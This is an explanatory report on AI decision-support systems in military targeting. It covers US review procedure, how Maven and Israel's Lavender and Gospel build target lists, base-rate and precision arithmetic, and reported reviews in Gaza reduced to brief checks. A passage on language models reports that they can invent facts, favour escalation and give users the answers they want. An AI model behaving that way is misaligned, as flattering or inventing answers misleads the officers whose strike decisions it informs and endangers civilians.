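# AI decision support in military targeting and the loss of human review under time pressure

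## What is AI decision support in targeting, and what checks does a target normally pass?

AI decision support in military targeting is the use of software to find, rank and propose people, buildings or other objects for attack, while a person decides whether to strike. The software usually produces a list of targets, often in order of priority. Armed forces have long used computers for such work. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees; newer ones learn patterns from large volumes of data. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reviews reported uses by the United States, by Israel in Gaza and in the war between Russia and Ukraine. It cautions that outsiders can seldom establish what part a system played in a particular strike.

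Most of the controversy is about review, meaning all the human checks between proposing a target and ordering a strike on it. Advocates of the software hope that quicker, better-informed decisions will bring military advantage and perhaps spare civilians. Critics fear that it proposes targets faster than people can check them.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system processes data and gives a person information or a recommendation, and the person decides. A program that puts a vehicle at the top of an officer's screen is decision support, even if the officer agrees within seconds. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention, as when a drone picks out the same vehicle and dives at it. Diplomats at the United Nations have spent years discussing autonomous weapons, and Nadibaidze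 and colleagues think this focus has drawn attention away from decision-support systems, which may have more influence on how armies fight.

AI decision support systems differ in what they do for the user. Descriptive systems present information, for instance by showing enemy positions on a map. Predictive systems make estimates, such as whether a person belongs to an armed group. Prescriptive systems recommend a target or a weapon. One product may do all three. Wood and colleagues treat processing intelligence separately from recommending targets, because a criticism of one kind of system does not always apply to another. An officer misled by a wrong map label makes a different mistake from one who accepts a bad recommendation, and different checks would catch each.

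Formally, a human still makes the final decision. Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that having a person in the process does not guarantee good judgement, and they record a widespread concern that reviewers will become "rubber stamps". They are wary even of the word "support", because it presumes that the software helps. The value of the human decision depends on what the reviewer can find out, and from whom, before approving a target.

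### One building, from record to launch

The fullest public account of the checks comes from three documents by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Much of it is in *Target Development Standards* (2016), a manual of some 230 pages that appeared online in November 2021. The Pentagon was not sure how it got there, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*. The rest is in *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) and *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the general doctrine on targeting. The military has since replaced the 2015 instruction, so current practice may differ in detail. All three documents describe how the process should run and are not evidence of how a given command ran it.

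Suppose an analyst believes that a building is an enemy headquarters. The building enters what soldiers call the kill chain, the steps from the first intelligence about a target to the strike and the assessment of its effect. Because there is time to plan the strike, the building is called a deliberate target.

The first step is to create an intelligence record. Any command, service or agency may nominate a building, and staff enter its location, a description and a code for its function in the Modernized Integrated Database, the military's central store of such records. A secondary school, for example, has the code 49610. Reviewers who were not involved in the nomination then check whether the record is complete and properly documented, and send it back with reasons if it is not. This catches careless work, but a complete record could still get through even if the building changed hands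 five years ago.

Analysts are supposed to catch that kind of change by checking imagery. When they revalidate an aimpoint, the exact spot the weapon is to hit, they must use current imagery to confirm the structure's status and function. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend doing this every five years but let each command set its own interval. A stricter rule applies shortly before a strike, when the imagery used for the damage estimate should be no more than 90 days old. The joint force commander may extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change among the protected places nearby. However, the Joint Chiefs of Staff add in a footnote that the 90-day rule does not imply a duty to update the database, so a command can have a recent photograph of a building but an old record of it.

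The next step is vetting, in which the intelligence agencies judge whether the record describes the building's function correctly. The standard participants are the Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. Each votes to concur, to concur with comments, not to concur, or to abstain. The routine deadline is ten working days, and a session should cover about 20 candidates so that the agencies have time to assess them. An agency with no expertise or intelligence on the building must abstain and state why. If a vote never arrives, staff must tell the officer who validates the target that it is missing, and may not record it as an abstention, so that silence is not taken for agreement.

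During validation, a lawyer makes a recommendation, and then a designated officer, typically the head of operations or a representative, decides whether the proposed target fits the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement. This happens once for planning and again for attack, because circumstances around the target may have changed in between. Some targets pass with conditions, such as a limit on when or how forces may strike them.

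Staff also compare the target list with the no-strike list, a register of protected places that may not be attacked. Schools, hospitals, places of worship and refugee camps belong to its most sensitive category. The comparison is meant to catch protected places listed as targets by mistake, and commands must repeat it whenever either list changes. However, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commands to begin the no-strike list by searching the same database for the codes of protected functions. A school that the database still lists as a barracks would not come up in that search, and the comparison would show no conflict. Reports from other government departments and coalition partners can fill such gaps, and a command may add a place to the no-strike list before anyone has verified it.

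The collateral damage estimate is a forecast of the harm to civilians and civilian property. Analysts work through five questions:

- Has someone positively identified the target?
- Are there protected people or objects within range of the weapon's effects?
- Would another weapon or method reduce the harm and still do the job?
- How many civilian casualties are likely?
- Would the harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and must a higher commander decide?

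The estimate should show whether there is a clinic next door or the bomb is too large for the street, but it is a poor safeguard against a misidentified target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded the first question in the 2015 edition to reflect that identification is not primarily the estimating analyst's responsibility.

Until recently, civilian-harm teams often reviewed targets too. These US military staff map civilian presence around targets and propose less harmful options. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports that their review had become routine in recent years but was never mandatory. Its sources are unnamed officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry into a strike at Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026.

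If the building passes these checks, a subordinate command nominates it for attack, a board merges and ranks the nominations, and the joint force commander or a delegate approves the final list. Planners match forces to the target and a crew launches the weapon. The crew also has to use judgment, since operators and controllers share the duty to identify the target accurately and look for protected places nearby. Approval lapses when the supporting intelligence is older than the limit set by the command. The target then comes off the list and should go through vetting and validation again.

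The rules do not bind equally at every point.

| Check | Status |
|---|---|
| Independent review of the intelligence record | Required |
| Vetting by intelligence agencies | Strongly advised; a commander may forgo it |
| Validation, with a lawyer's recommendation | Required; the commander may delegate it |
| Comparison with the no-strike list | Required |
| Imagery no more than 90 days old | Expected; a commander may accept 180 days |
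| Collateral damage estimate | Required |
| Review by a civilian-harm team | Optional |
| Approval of the final list | Required; the commander may delegate it |

Commands may also adapt validation and listing to their timetable, as long as authorised people still make the decisions. A commander could skip vetting, rely on five-month-old pictures and leave out the civilian-harm team without breaking any of these published rules, but might still breach the legal duty to take feasible precautions.

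Software now does part of this work. The US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines intelligence and manages targets. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that it is used between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, which includes assessing how they fit an operation's objectives. The officials said Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes before the attack on Iran. Preparing the list faster does not speed up the later review by lawyers and commanders.

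### What is public about Israel

Far less is known about Israel's procedure than about the American one. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, assembled an account from officials' statements, press reports, interviews and data that the Israeli military had apparently put online by mistake. The account describes the tools in some detail but gives no sequence of approvals. One tool, the Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Another, Lavender, scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers reportedly choose the score above which a person can become a target. The military has acknowledged a tool like Lavender only in general terms, as a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". That description implies that the decision also rests on other evidence, but Human Rights Watch could not document how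 far officers combined the tools with other intelligence.

The stray data resemble part of a collateral damage estimate. They divide Gaza into 620 blocks and include population figures that match a ten-year-old census, along with information on where civilians had moved. Human Rights Watch could not confirm the data's origin or purpose, but it thinks the military used them partly to project civilian harm. This material does not make clear who had to see such a projection before a strike, or who could refuse approval because of it.

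### Targets that appear at short notice

A dynamic target arises during operations, and forces strike it at short notice, usually within the current 24-hour period. A typical case is a missile launcher driving out of a tunnel. It may be gone in twenty minutes, so there is no time for a ten-day vetting round. Forces find the target, fix its position, track it, choose the means of attack and engage it.

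The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of diligence to dynamic targets, which go through a shorter process, but accept less detail in the target's file. The file is complete once it holds enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for a strike. Staff must still check the target against the no-strike list, and estimate and reduce collateral damage as necessary. The joint force commander may accept a higher risk for a few especially dangerous or fleeting targets, such as a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction towards the force. Only that commander may put a target in this class.

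Some targets that are struck quickly were examined long before. An on-call target has already been through deliberate planning and is held until it appears, and a known target left off the day's schedule may already have passed validation. The time between sighting and launch is therefore a poor measure of how carefully a target was checked, and so is the number of strikes. The Los Angeles Times reports that more than 1,000 Iranian targets were hit in the first 24 hours of the American attack, but analysts could in principle have built up the files on those targets over years. Officials said that the order for an overwhelming assault compressed the time for finalising those targets, which is better evidence of how carefully they were checked.

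The vetting rules offer a reasonable way to distinguish necessary speed from a shortcut. A command may ask the agencies to respond within 48 hours or less, but it must give a specific reason, such as an imminent opportunity to strike or an unplanned requirement. Citing "operational necessity" alone is not enough, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff forbid using expedited vetting to speed up routine target development. A moving launcher justifies the faster process, while a building that has stood in the same place for a decade does so only if something about the operation makes it urgent.

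### Four ways in which review weakens

"Losing" human review can mean different things. The simplest is that someone leaves out a step, as when a commander skips vetting or planners don't involve the civilian-harm team. This tends to leave a trace, because a vote or signature is missing and an investigator can ask who decided to do without it.

A step can also get less time. Reviewing twenty candidate targets over ten working days means two a day, while reviewing them in 48 hours means ten a day. Everyone may still vote, and the record will look the same, but analysts lose time in which they might have checked an older photograph and noticed a new wall.

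Loss of staff has a similar effect. The civilian harm team at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, shrank from ten people to one, according to people with direct knowledge who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. One person can look at fewer targets than ten can, even without a tight deadline. Someone who has no part in a battle may also decide to cut the posts long before it begins.

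The hardest weakness to see is review without independent information. Even with everyone present and a reasonable deadline, the reviewers have only the record they are supposed to be checking. One example is the no-strike list that inherits a wrong code from the database. Decision-support software could create the same problem if an officer checks its recommendation on a screen that shows only the data the software used. More time would not help that officer much, but calling someone with a different source might.

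The argument to be tested is that commanders who are short of time cut their own review procedures because they expect striking sooner to give them an operational advantage over the enemy, and that AI decision support adds to this temptation by supplying more targets, and earlier, than the existing checks can handle.

If that is right, we would expect steps to be cut and deadlines shortened when pressure rises, on the orders of people who think they will gain from the speed. A staff cut made in peacetime for political or budgetary reasons does not fit this argument well. Neither does a database entry that nobody corrected for years, even if the consequences come during a hurried campaign.

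## How does software turn surveillance data into a target list?

Software can help produce a target list by detecting objects in imagery, scoring people by how closely they resemble known fighters, combining feeds from many sensors into one record, and ranking the results against the aims of an operation. The American system Maven detects objects, combines data and ranks results, while the Israeli system Lavender, according to press reports, scores people. Neither military has published a full technical description. Most of what outsiders know comes from journalists, a few talks and writings by officers, and researchers who watched exercises.

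### Detecting objects in imagery

To build a detector, people draw a box around each truck or tank in thousands of images and label it. Developers then adjust a model until its boxes agree with the human ones. Given a new frame of drone video, the model produces its own boxes, each with a label such as "vehicle" and a score for how strongly the pixels match. Someone has to choose the minimum score for a box to appear on the analyst's screen. A lower minimum finds more tanks but also marks more rocks and other objects by mistake.

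Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, began in 2017. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn* that developers trained its models for Somalia on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Katrina Manson, a journalist and author of a book on the programme, told Texas Public Radio (2026) that some of the earliest models were first trained to recognise wedding cakes and bridal veils. On the battlefield, they misidentified trees as people and a cloud as a school bus.

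A detector works best on scenes like those in its training images. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System. Soldiers noticed the algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and consulted the developers, who improved it. That kind of fix is more practical in an exercise programme with a 90-day development cycle than on the first day of a war.

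Software can correctly detect a vehicle without showing whether its passengers are fighters. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the men inside were killed, and a third, named Barakat, lost his right arm. He says they were farm labourers driving home; the US military rejected his claim, according to Shabibi.

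### Scoring people by their resemblance to fighters

The best technical evidence about person-scoring is a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division. He described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that was first used in Gaza in 2021 and uses a method called positive-unlabelled learning. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

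The army supplies a list of people it believes belong to an armed group, and developers use them as positive examples to train the software. Everyone else is unlabelled, including civilians and undiscovered fighters. The software then finds characteristics that are more common on the army's list than in the rest of the population. Since nobody has confirmed who in the unlabelled group is a civilian, developers can't simply count how many civilians the software marks by mistake.

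Errors in the training labels carry over into the target list. The Israeli magazine +972, citing unnamed intelligence sources, reported that Lavender's training data included some civil defence workers (cited in Meyer, 2024, *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*). If so, the software would have learned to treat the habits of rescue workers as signs of membership, and would have given other rescue workers higher scores. Human Rights Watch raises a similar worry about how terms are defined. Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups, and labels based on definitions that broad would teach the model to look for activists.

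The characteristics are called features. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, suggests some for a "target machine" much like Lavender, including sharing a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) calls these proxy features because they stand in for the fact that matters legally. Changing phones is a weak proxy compared with a uniform, which strongly indicates membership of an army, so the software has to combine many features. In Wolf's invented example, someone who shows all ten features has a 90% probability of being a fighter, and someone missing one has a probability of 80% or 75%, depending on which one.

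The meaning of a feature can also change. Moving house several times in a year may be unusual in peacetime, but in October 2023 Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza. A model trained on earlier habits could have raised the scores of displaced families. No public evidence shows whether Lavender had this fault or whether its developers corrected for it.

The software reportedly gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Wolf interprets the score as the probability that a person is a fighter, whereas Meyer describes it as reflecting how many characteristics the person matched. A person could match 80% of the characteristics and still have only a 30% chance of being a fighter. Developers could treat the score as a probability only after checking what share of people with that score were fighters.

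Officers face a trade-off when they choose the threshold. Wolf imagines a system in which 99% of people who match every feature are fighters, but only half of all fighters match every feature. If the army requires a full match, it misses the other half. Lowering the threshold adds more fighters to the list, but also more civilians. An officer who needs more targets can therefore lengthen the list by changing one number, without any new intelligence.

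The Israeli military denies using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. The 2023 presentation is hard to reconcile with that denial, though it does not prove that Lavender is the tool the officer described. Wolf uses the +972 account as an illustration and takes no position on whether it is true.

### Combining many feeds into one record

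Data fusion means linking separate reports that appear to concern the same thing. For example, a satellite image shows a vehicle at certain coordinates, radar detects an object there through cloud, and a phone sends a signal from nearby. The software matches these reports by place and time and shows the analyst one point on a map. Manson described the result to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) as "Google Earth for war", with dots that show each object's elevation, its coordinates and whether it is friend or foe. According to the newsletter article *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven outlines potential targets in yellow, and friendly forces, schools and hospitals in blue.

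Combining surveillance data in one system has advantages. Probasco describes the process without Maven as manual and prone to error, from collecting the data to obtaining permission to fire. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data. An analyst with one map is more likely to notice a clinic beside a depot than an analyst switching between eight programs.

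Analysts disagree about how far software goes beyond this in the Israeli case. Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably applies positive-unlabelled learning to buildings. In RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, the defence researcher Noah Sylvia considers it more likely that software finds patterns in the intelligence and people create the target. He infers this from the difficulty of the task and commanders' limited trust in AI, without inside knowledge of the system.

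Fusion can also hide the age of information. Suppose an old database entry still lists a school as a barracks, and yesterday a satellite photographed two trucks at its gate. The software links the photograph to the entry, and the record now has yesterday's date. The map shows a barracks with recent activity, and the ranking step and a summary of the site use the same label. An analyst may then count three items that agree, although all three take the building's function from the same old entry. US officials have reportedly blamed outdated intelligence for the strike at Minab, though O'Connor (2026) notes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon has not released its inquiry.

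Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error.

Live data can also mislead. Phones are an unreliable way to locate people in a war, because people lose handsets, swap them and change numbers, and cell towers give only an approximate position. Israel reportedly used phone locations to track how many people had left parts of Gaza. Human Rights Watch points out that Israel had also cut the electricity people needed to charge their phones. A district full of families with dead batteries could look deserted, and a collateral damage estimate based on the phone data would be too low.

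### Ranking the targets

Ranking puts candidates in the order a commander may want to strike them. In the exercises that Probasco studied, soldiers found and identified potential targets, filtered them down to the lawful ones, set priorities and assigned each target to a firing unit. The right order depends on the operation. Launchers come first if the aim is to stop missile attacks, and radars come first if the aim is to open a route for aircraft.

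Probasco leaves out Maven's operational details because the military still uses the system, but an invented rule shows how a ranking can hide a doubtful identification. Suppose the software multiplies a target's importance, out of 100, by the confidence in its identification. A headquarters with an importance of 100 and a confidence of 40% gets 40 points. A truck park with an importance of 30 and a confidence of 95% gets 28.5. The headquarters ranks first, even though its identification is probably wrong. An officer who saw only the ranking could easily assume that the headquarters was the more reliably identified target.

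The software also ranks targets without evaluating the commander's aims. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. In his view, this use does not address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory.

### What language models are reported to add

Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven used large language models, which are programs that process and write text, alongside computer vision in the war against Iran. Manson said one of these models was Anthropic's Claude. Two unnamed people familiar with the work told the Washington Post that Maven with Claude had proposed hundreds of targets before the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026),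 which relays the report, adds that the system analyses the results of strikes. Palantir and Anthropic declined to comment, and the Pentagon did not immediately respond.

The sources credit the combination, so they do not show what Claude did by itself. According to The Guardian, as relayed in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, Palantir's system also recommends weapons, taking account of stocks and past performance against similar targets, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. It is also unclear whether a language model does this. Either way, a legal assessment based on the fused record would inherit the record's mistakes.

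Baker (2026) argues in *Kill Chain* that the attention to Claude is misplaced, because the targeting for the campaign ran on Maven. Probasco's study partly supports him. In 2024, well before the war, she described a system that applied computer vision to sensor data and carried a strike request through to approval.

Language models bring new kinds of error. In GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI war machine*, Manson says the US military knows that these models can invent facts, favour escalation and give users the answers they want, but does not yet have sufficient fixes. An analyst can check a detector's box against the image underneath it, but has to go back to the original reports to catch an invented sentence in a summary. This takes up some of the time the summary was meant to save.

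### What "90% accurate" can mean

Suppose software scores 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. At the chosen threshold, it marks 90% of the fighters, or 27,000 people. It also wrongly marks 1% of the other 970,000 adults, which adds 9,700 people to the list. The list now has 36,700 names. Its precision is about 74%, meaning that more than one in four people on it are not fighters.

If the software wrongly marks only 0.1% of the civilians, 970 of them go on the list and precision rises to about 97%. Lowering this error rate by less than one percentage point accounts for most of the difference between a poor list and a fairly good one.

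In general, let *p* be the share of fighters in the population, *s* the share of fighters the software finds, and *f* the share of others it wrongly marks. Then:

precision = (*s* × *p*) / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

The share *p*, called the base rate, can change the precision even when the software stays the same. If only 3,000 of the million adults are fighters, the software finds 2,700 of them but also marks 9,970 people who are not fighters, so precision drops to about 21%. A test on a sample of half fighters and half civilians would have shown a precision of about 99%.

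"90% accurate" could therefore describe very different lists. Each row below assumes that the software finds 27,000 of the 30,000 fighters.

| Possible meaning of "90% accurate" | Others on the list | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| It classifies 90% of fighters and 90% of others correctly | 97,000 | 22% |
| It finds 90% of fighters and wrongly marks 1% of others | 9,700 | 74% |
| 90% of the people on the list are fighters | 3,000 | 90% |

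Overall accuracy, the share of all people classified correctly, is especially misleading when fighters are rare. A program that marked nobody as a fighter would classify 97% of this population correctly but find no fighters. Unnamed sources reportedly put Lavender's accuracy at 90%, and Meyer's wording, "90% accurate in identifying militants", could describe any row of the table.

Even specialists sometimes confuse the two measures. Wolf defines the false positive rate as the share of non-targets who are wrongly marked, but some of his examples use the term for the share of marked people who are not targets. In the first example above, these shares are 1% and 26%, respectively.

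Human review can improve a list after the software produces it. To raise precision from 74% to 97% by review alone, reviewers would have to catch nine in ten of the 9,700 people wrongly marked, without removing any fighters. Reviewing the whole list at ten minutes a name would take about 6,100 hours, or a month for 20 people working ten hours every day.

### Accuracy figures for American systems

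The available figures for Maven are second-hand and are about detecting objects, not scoring people. The earliest come from a Defense One report that Deep Blue Horizon (2017) reposted. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* and Nordot both repeat the best-known comparison with human analysts, which comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. A Lawfare review of Manson's book and another book review, *Point, click, destroy*, give more figures.

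| Date | Conditions | Reported result | Relayed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Video from a small drone in the Middle East; people, cars and types of building | About 60% correct after a few days, about 80% after just over a week | Deep Blue Horizon |
| Early years of Maven | Field use by special operations forces | More than half of detections wrong | Lawfare |
| Reported in 2024 | Tests involving the 18th Airborne Corps | Maven about 60%, human analysts 84% | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |
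| Reported in 2024 | Identifying tanks in snow | Maven 30% | Nordot |
| Undated, long after deployment in Ukraine | Searching an area of ground | Ten incorrect detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |

The figures from Maven's early years are out of date and describe software that developers were still changing from week to week. The 2024 comparison is also too old to describe the system used against Iran in 2026. Maven may have improved a great deal since then, but no newer official figure seems to be public. The 2024 tests still suggest that a single average is a poor guide, since the result fell by half in snow, and *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* notes that the training data was weighted towards deserts.

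It is also unclear whether "60%" is the share of tanks that Maven found or the share of its detections that were correct. The Ukrainian figure counts false alarms, so it can't be compared directly with the others, but it shows how base rates affect imagery analysis. If an area of 100 square kilometres contains 50 tanks, and a detector finds 60% of them while making ten false detections per square kilometre, the analyst receives 30 correct detections and 1,000 false ones, so only about 3% of the detections are correct.

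Human analysts also make mistakes. In the 2024 tests they failed about one time in six, and Lawfare recounts a live American raid in which an algorithm noticed someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. A person and a detector that make different mistakes could do better together than either alone, provided the person has time to look at the picture. None of these figures measures how often reviewers approve a wrong target, and Shabibi reports that the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria aided by Maven's algorithms remains classified.

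## How did Israel use AI-generated target lists in Gaza, and what did human review consist of?

The Israeli military used software in Gaza to add buildings and people to its target lists faster than analysts could by hand. The military and its critics agree on this and agree that a person had to approve a strike, but they disagree about what that person had to check first. Intelligence officers, almost all of them unnamed, told journalists that early in the war the check on a suspected junior militant sometimes consisted only of confirming that he was male. The military says its rules require an analyst to examine every target independently.

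### The target bank runs low

Before the war, Unit 8200 kept a "target bank", a list of precise coordinates for infrastructure and people belonging to Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, and to Hezbollah in Lebanon. Dwoskin (2024) investigated the bank for the Washington Post in *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, which the NZ Herald reprinted. Three people familiar with the bank said analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date. Five people said a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate a target before it entered the bank.

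This work was slow. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the military had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas a new AI-based system produced 100 a day during the war of May 2021. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation with its sister publication Local Call, quotes the remark. Kochavi was comparing a slow year with days of war, so his figures probably exaggerate what the software contributed. However, the official in charge of the target bank also told the Jerusalem Post that, for the first time, the military could generate targets faster than it struck them.

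Officers told +972 Magazine that in earlier wars the air force had run out of targets of military value, after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021, at 100 to 200 strikes a day. In 2023 the military attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days by its own count, or about 430 a day. Two people familiar with the campaign told the Washington Post that the target bank ran low and that the Gospel refilled it quickly enough for the bombing to continue without a break. According to the NZ Herald reprint, the military announced on November 2, 2023, that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. The word "helped" doesn't specify how many of those targets analysts already knew about.

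The software accounts for only part of this volume. The military's spokesman said that 1,329 of the 2,687 targets bombed in the first five days were "power targets", a category that includes residential towers, universities and government offices. Officers who had previously worked on such targets told +972 Magazine that the purpose was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The air force's chief of staff said each of these attacks had a legitimate military target. A former intelligence official said he believed every building in Gaza has something of Hamas in it, so anyone who wants to turn a high-rise into a target can do so. If so, a reviewer who checked only for some connection to Hamas would have approved nearly all of these attacks, however long the review took.

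The people producing targets also had reasons to hurry. In 2019, the military set up a Targets Administrative Division with hundreds of officers and soldiers. One of them said they worked from a checklist, had no time to examine a target in depth, and believed their superiors judged them by how many targets they generated.

### From a name to a bombed house

The most detailed account of Lavender in use is *‘Lavender’* (2024), which +972 Magazine published with Local Call in April. It draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had worked with AI-generated targets, and it identifies those it quotes by letters such as A. and B. According to Fortune (2024), the magazine also shared the accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage is not independent confirmation.

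The officers trace the reliance on Lavender to a change in who could be a target. In earlier wars, they said, the military bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to "incriminate" the person by cross-checking evidence of his rank, finding his address and establishing when he was there. Staff could do this for a few dozen people. After Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240 on October 7, 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, regardless of rank. The list grew to tens of thousands of people, most of whom Israel had not routinely tracked. By this account, most of the reviewers' workload came from the commanders' decision to pursue junior members, which the software made feasible.

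For about two weeks, officers used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked, and the army approved general use after they found that 90% had been correctly identified as affiliated with Hamas. From then on, the officers said, the army expected them to treat a marking almost as an order, without examining the intelligence behind it. Four of the officers told +972 Magazine that Lavender marked some 37,000 people. The military denies that such a kill list exists.

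The 90% measures precision, because staff checked people the software had already marked. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would be mistakes, but the real number could well be higher. B., a senior officer, said that 37,000 was a peak and that the total depended on the threshold score. Superiors shouted at his team to bring more targets, and on days when the team had none above the usual threshold, it attacked at a lower threshold. Accuracy in a sample drawn at a strict threshold is a poor guide to accuracy among the names that a looser one adds. The staff also tested for affiliation with Hamas, which may be broader than membership of its military wing, and nobody has published how they decided which markings were correct. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* finds no indication that the military had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

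According to the officers, the military mostly located marked people at home, because its surveillance systems could easily link people in Gaza to a family house. Several programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", tracked thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them went indoors. Staff at first added several thousand names, including members of Hamas's elite force and anyone who had entered Israel on October 7. One officer said they later added everyone Lavender had marked. Another said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people on his own initiative, and that such decisions "were not made at high levels".

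Officers had reason to hurry once a man came home, since he may leave again within the hour. They had less reason to hurry the earlier decision about whether he belonged to an armed group. Staff could have spent days on that question, because it did not depend on where he was. The haste also seems to have weakened the check on his whereabouts. +972 Magazine reports that on several occasions a bomb struck a home when the marked man was not there, because officers had not verified his presence in real time.

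The officers disagree on how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. E. said it stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. If he is right, it was ending just as the army gave Lavender its general approval. Another officer placed the expansion to tens of thousands of names several weeks into the war, when Israeli brigades had entered Gaza. They may have served in different units, or one of them may misremember. Either way, the number of people marked cannot be taken as the number attacked, and there is no public count of how many of the 37,000 the military bombed.

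### The 20-second check

The figure of 20 seconds comes from B., who said he spent about that long on each target at this stage and dealt with dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human", apart from giving a stamp of approval. He was checking that the target was male, which he said takes little time to tell from a voice. The army assumed that a marked woman was a mistake, because the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women in their ranks. In B.'s account, the 20-second check was the only check on whether the target was the right person, but permission to bomb also depended on an estimate of civilian deaths.

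Later accounts have broadened the 20-second figure, which was originally one officer's estimate of his own work, not an average for the army. +972 Magazine's follow-up article, *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, attributes it to "intelligence officers". Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) relays it as an allegation about what "the analyst" does in practice. The claim that reviewers checked only whether the target was male has wider support, because +972 Magazine attributes it to its sources in general.

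That check could catch an error only when the person using the phone was a woman, such as a Hamas member's wife. If he had given the phone to his son or brother, the reviewer would hear a man and approve the strike. B. said this happened often and accounted for most of Lavender's errors. Other officers mentioned errors that the voice check would not have caught either, involving police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and men who shared a militant's name and nickname.

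Judging by B.'s own numbers, shortage of time was probably not the only reason the check was so short. Checking 60 names at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes. At five minutes each, it would take five hours, which is possible in a working day unless other duties filled the rest of his shift. He said they had checked more carefully at first and stopped when the system proved right most of the time. A colleague who defended the practice said that in war there is no time to incriminate every target, and that only senior commanders justified the effort. But he was also describing a decision about which targets deserved an analyst's attention.

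According to the Washington Post's sources, the target centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock in the early days of the war. They took anywhere from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender, according to the NZ Herald reprint. Two people said that a Lavender prediction needed two pieces of supporting human-derived intelligence before the war, and that the military reduced this to one when the war began. A soldier said that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male. This person thought it acceptable in war to cut the work in half but objected that "they sometimes cut all the work".

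The Post's figure of three minutes and B.'s estimate of 20 seconds may not conflict, because the Post's range covers buildings as well as people and may include steps that B. left out. The accounts agree on the male-only check. The Post's investigation appeared eight months later and drew on more than a dozen people, but both outlets protect their sources, so outsiders can't rule out that some people spoke to both.

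Another check seemed more substantial. The soldier told the Post that the military obtained real-time photographs of people inside their homes and used facial recognition to compare them with images of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, and the check would have shown when someone other than the target had his phone. But some soldiers worried that nobody was confirming that the man in the photograph was still an active member. If the database was wrong about his membership, an accurate match would not reveal the error.

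An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but former officials told the Post that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from software or from people. A commander who knew that Lavender was wrong one time in ten therefore could not tell which reports that error rate applied to.

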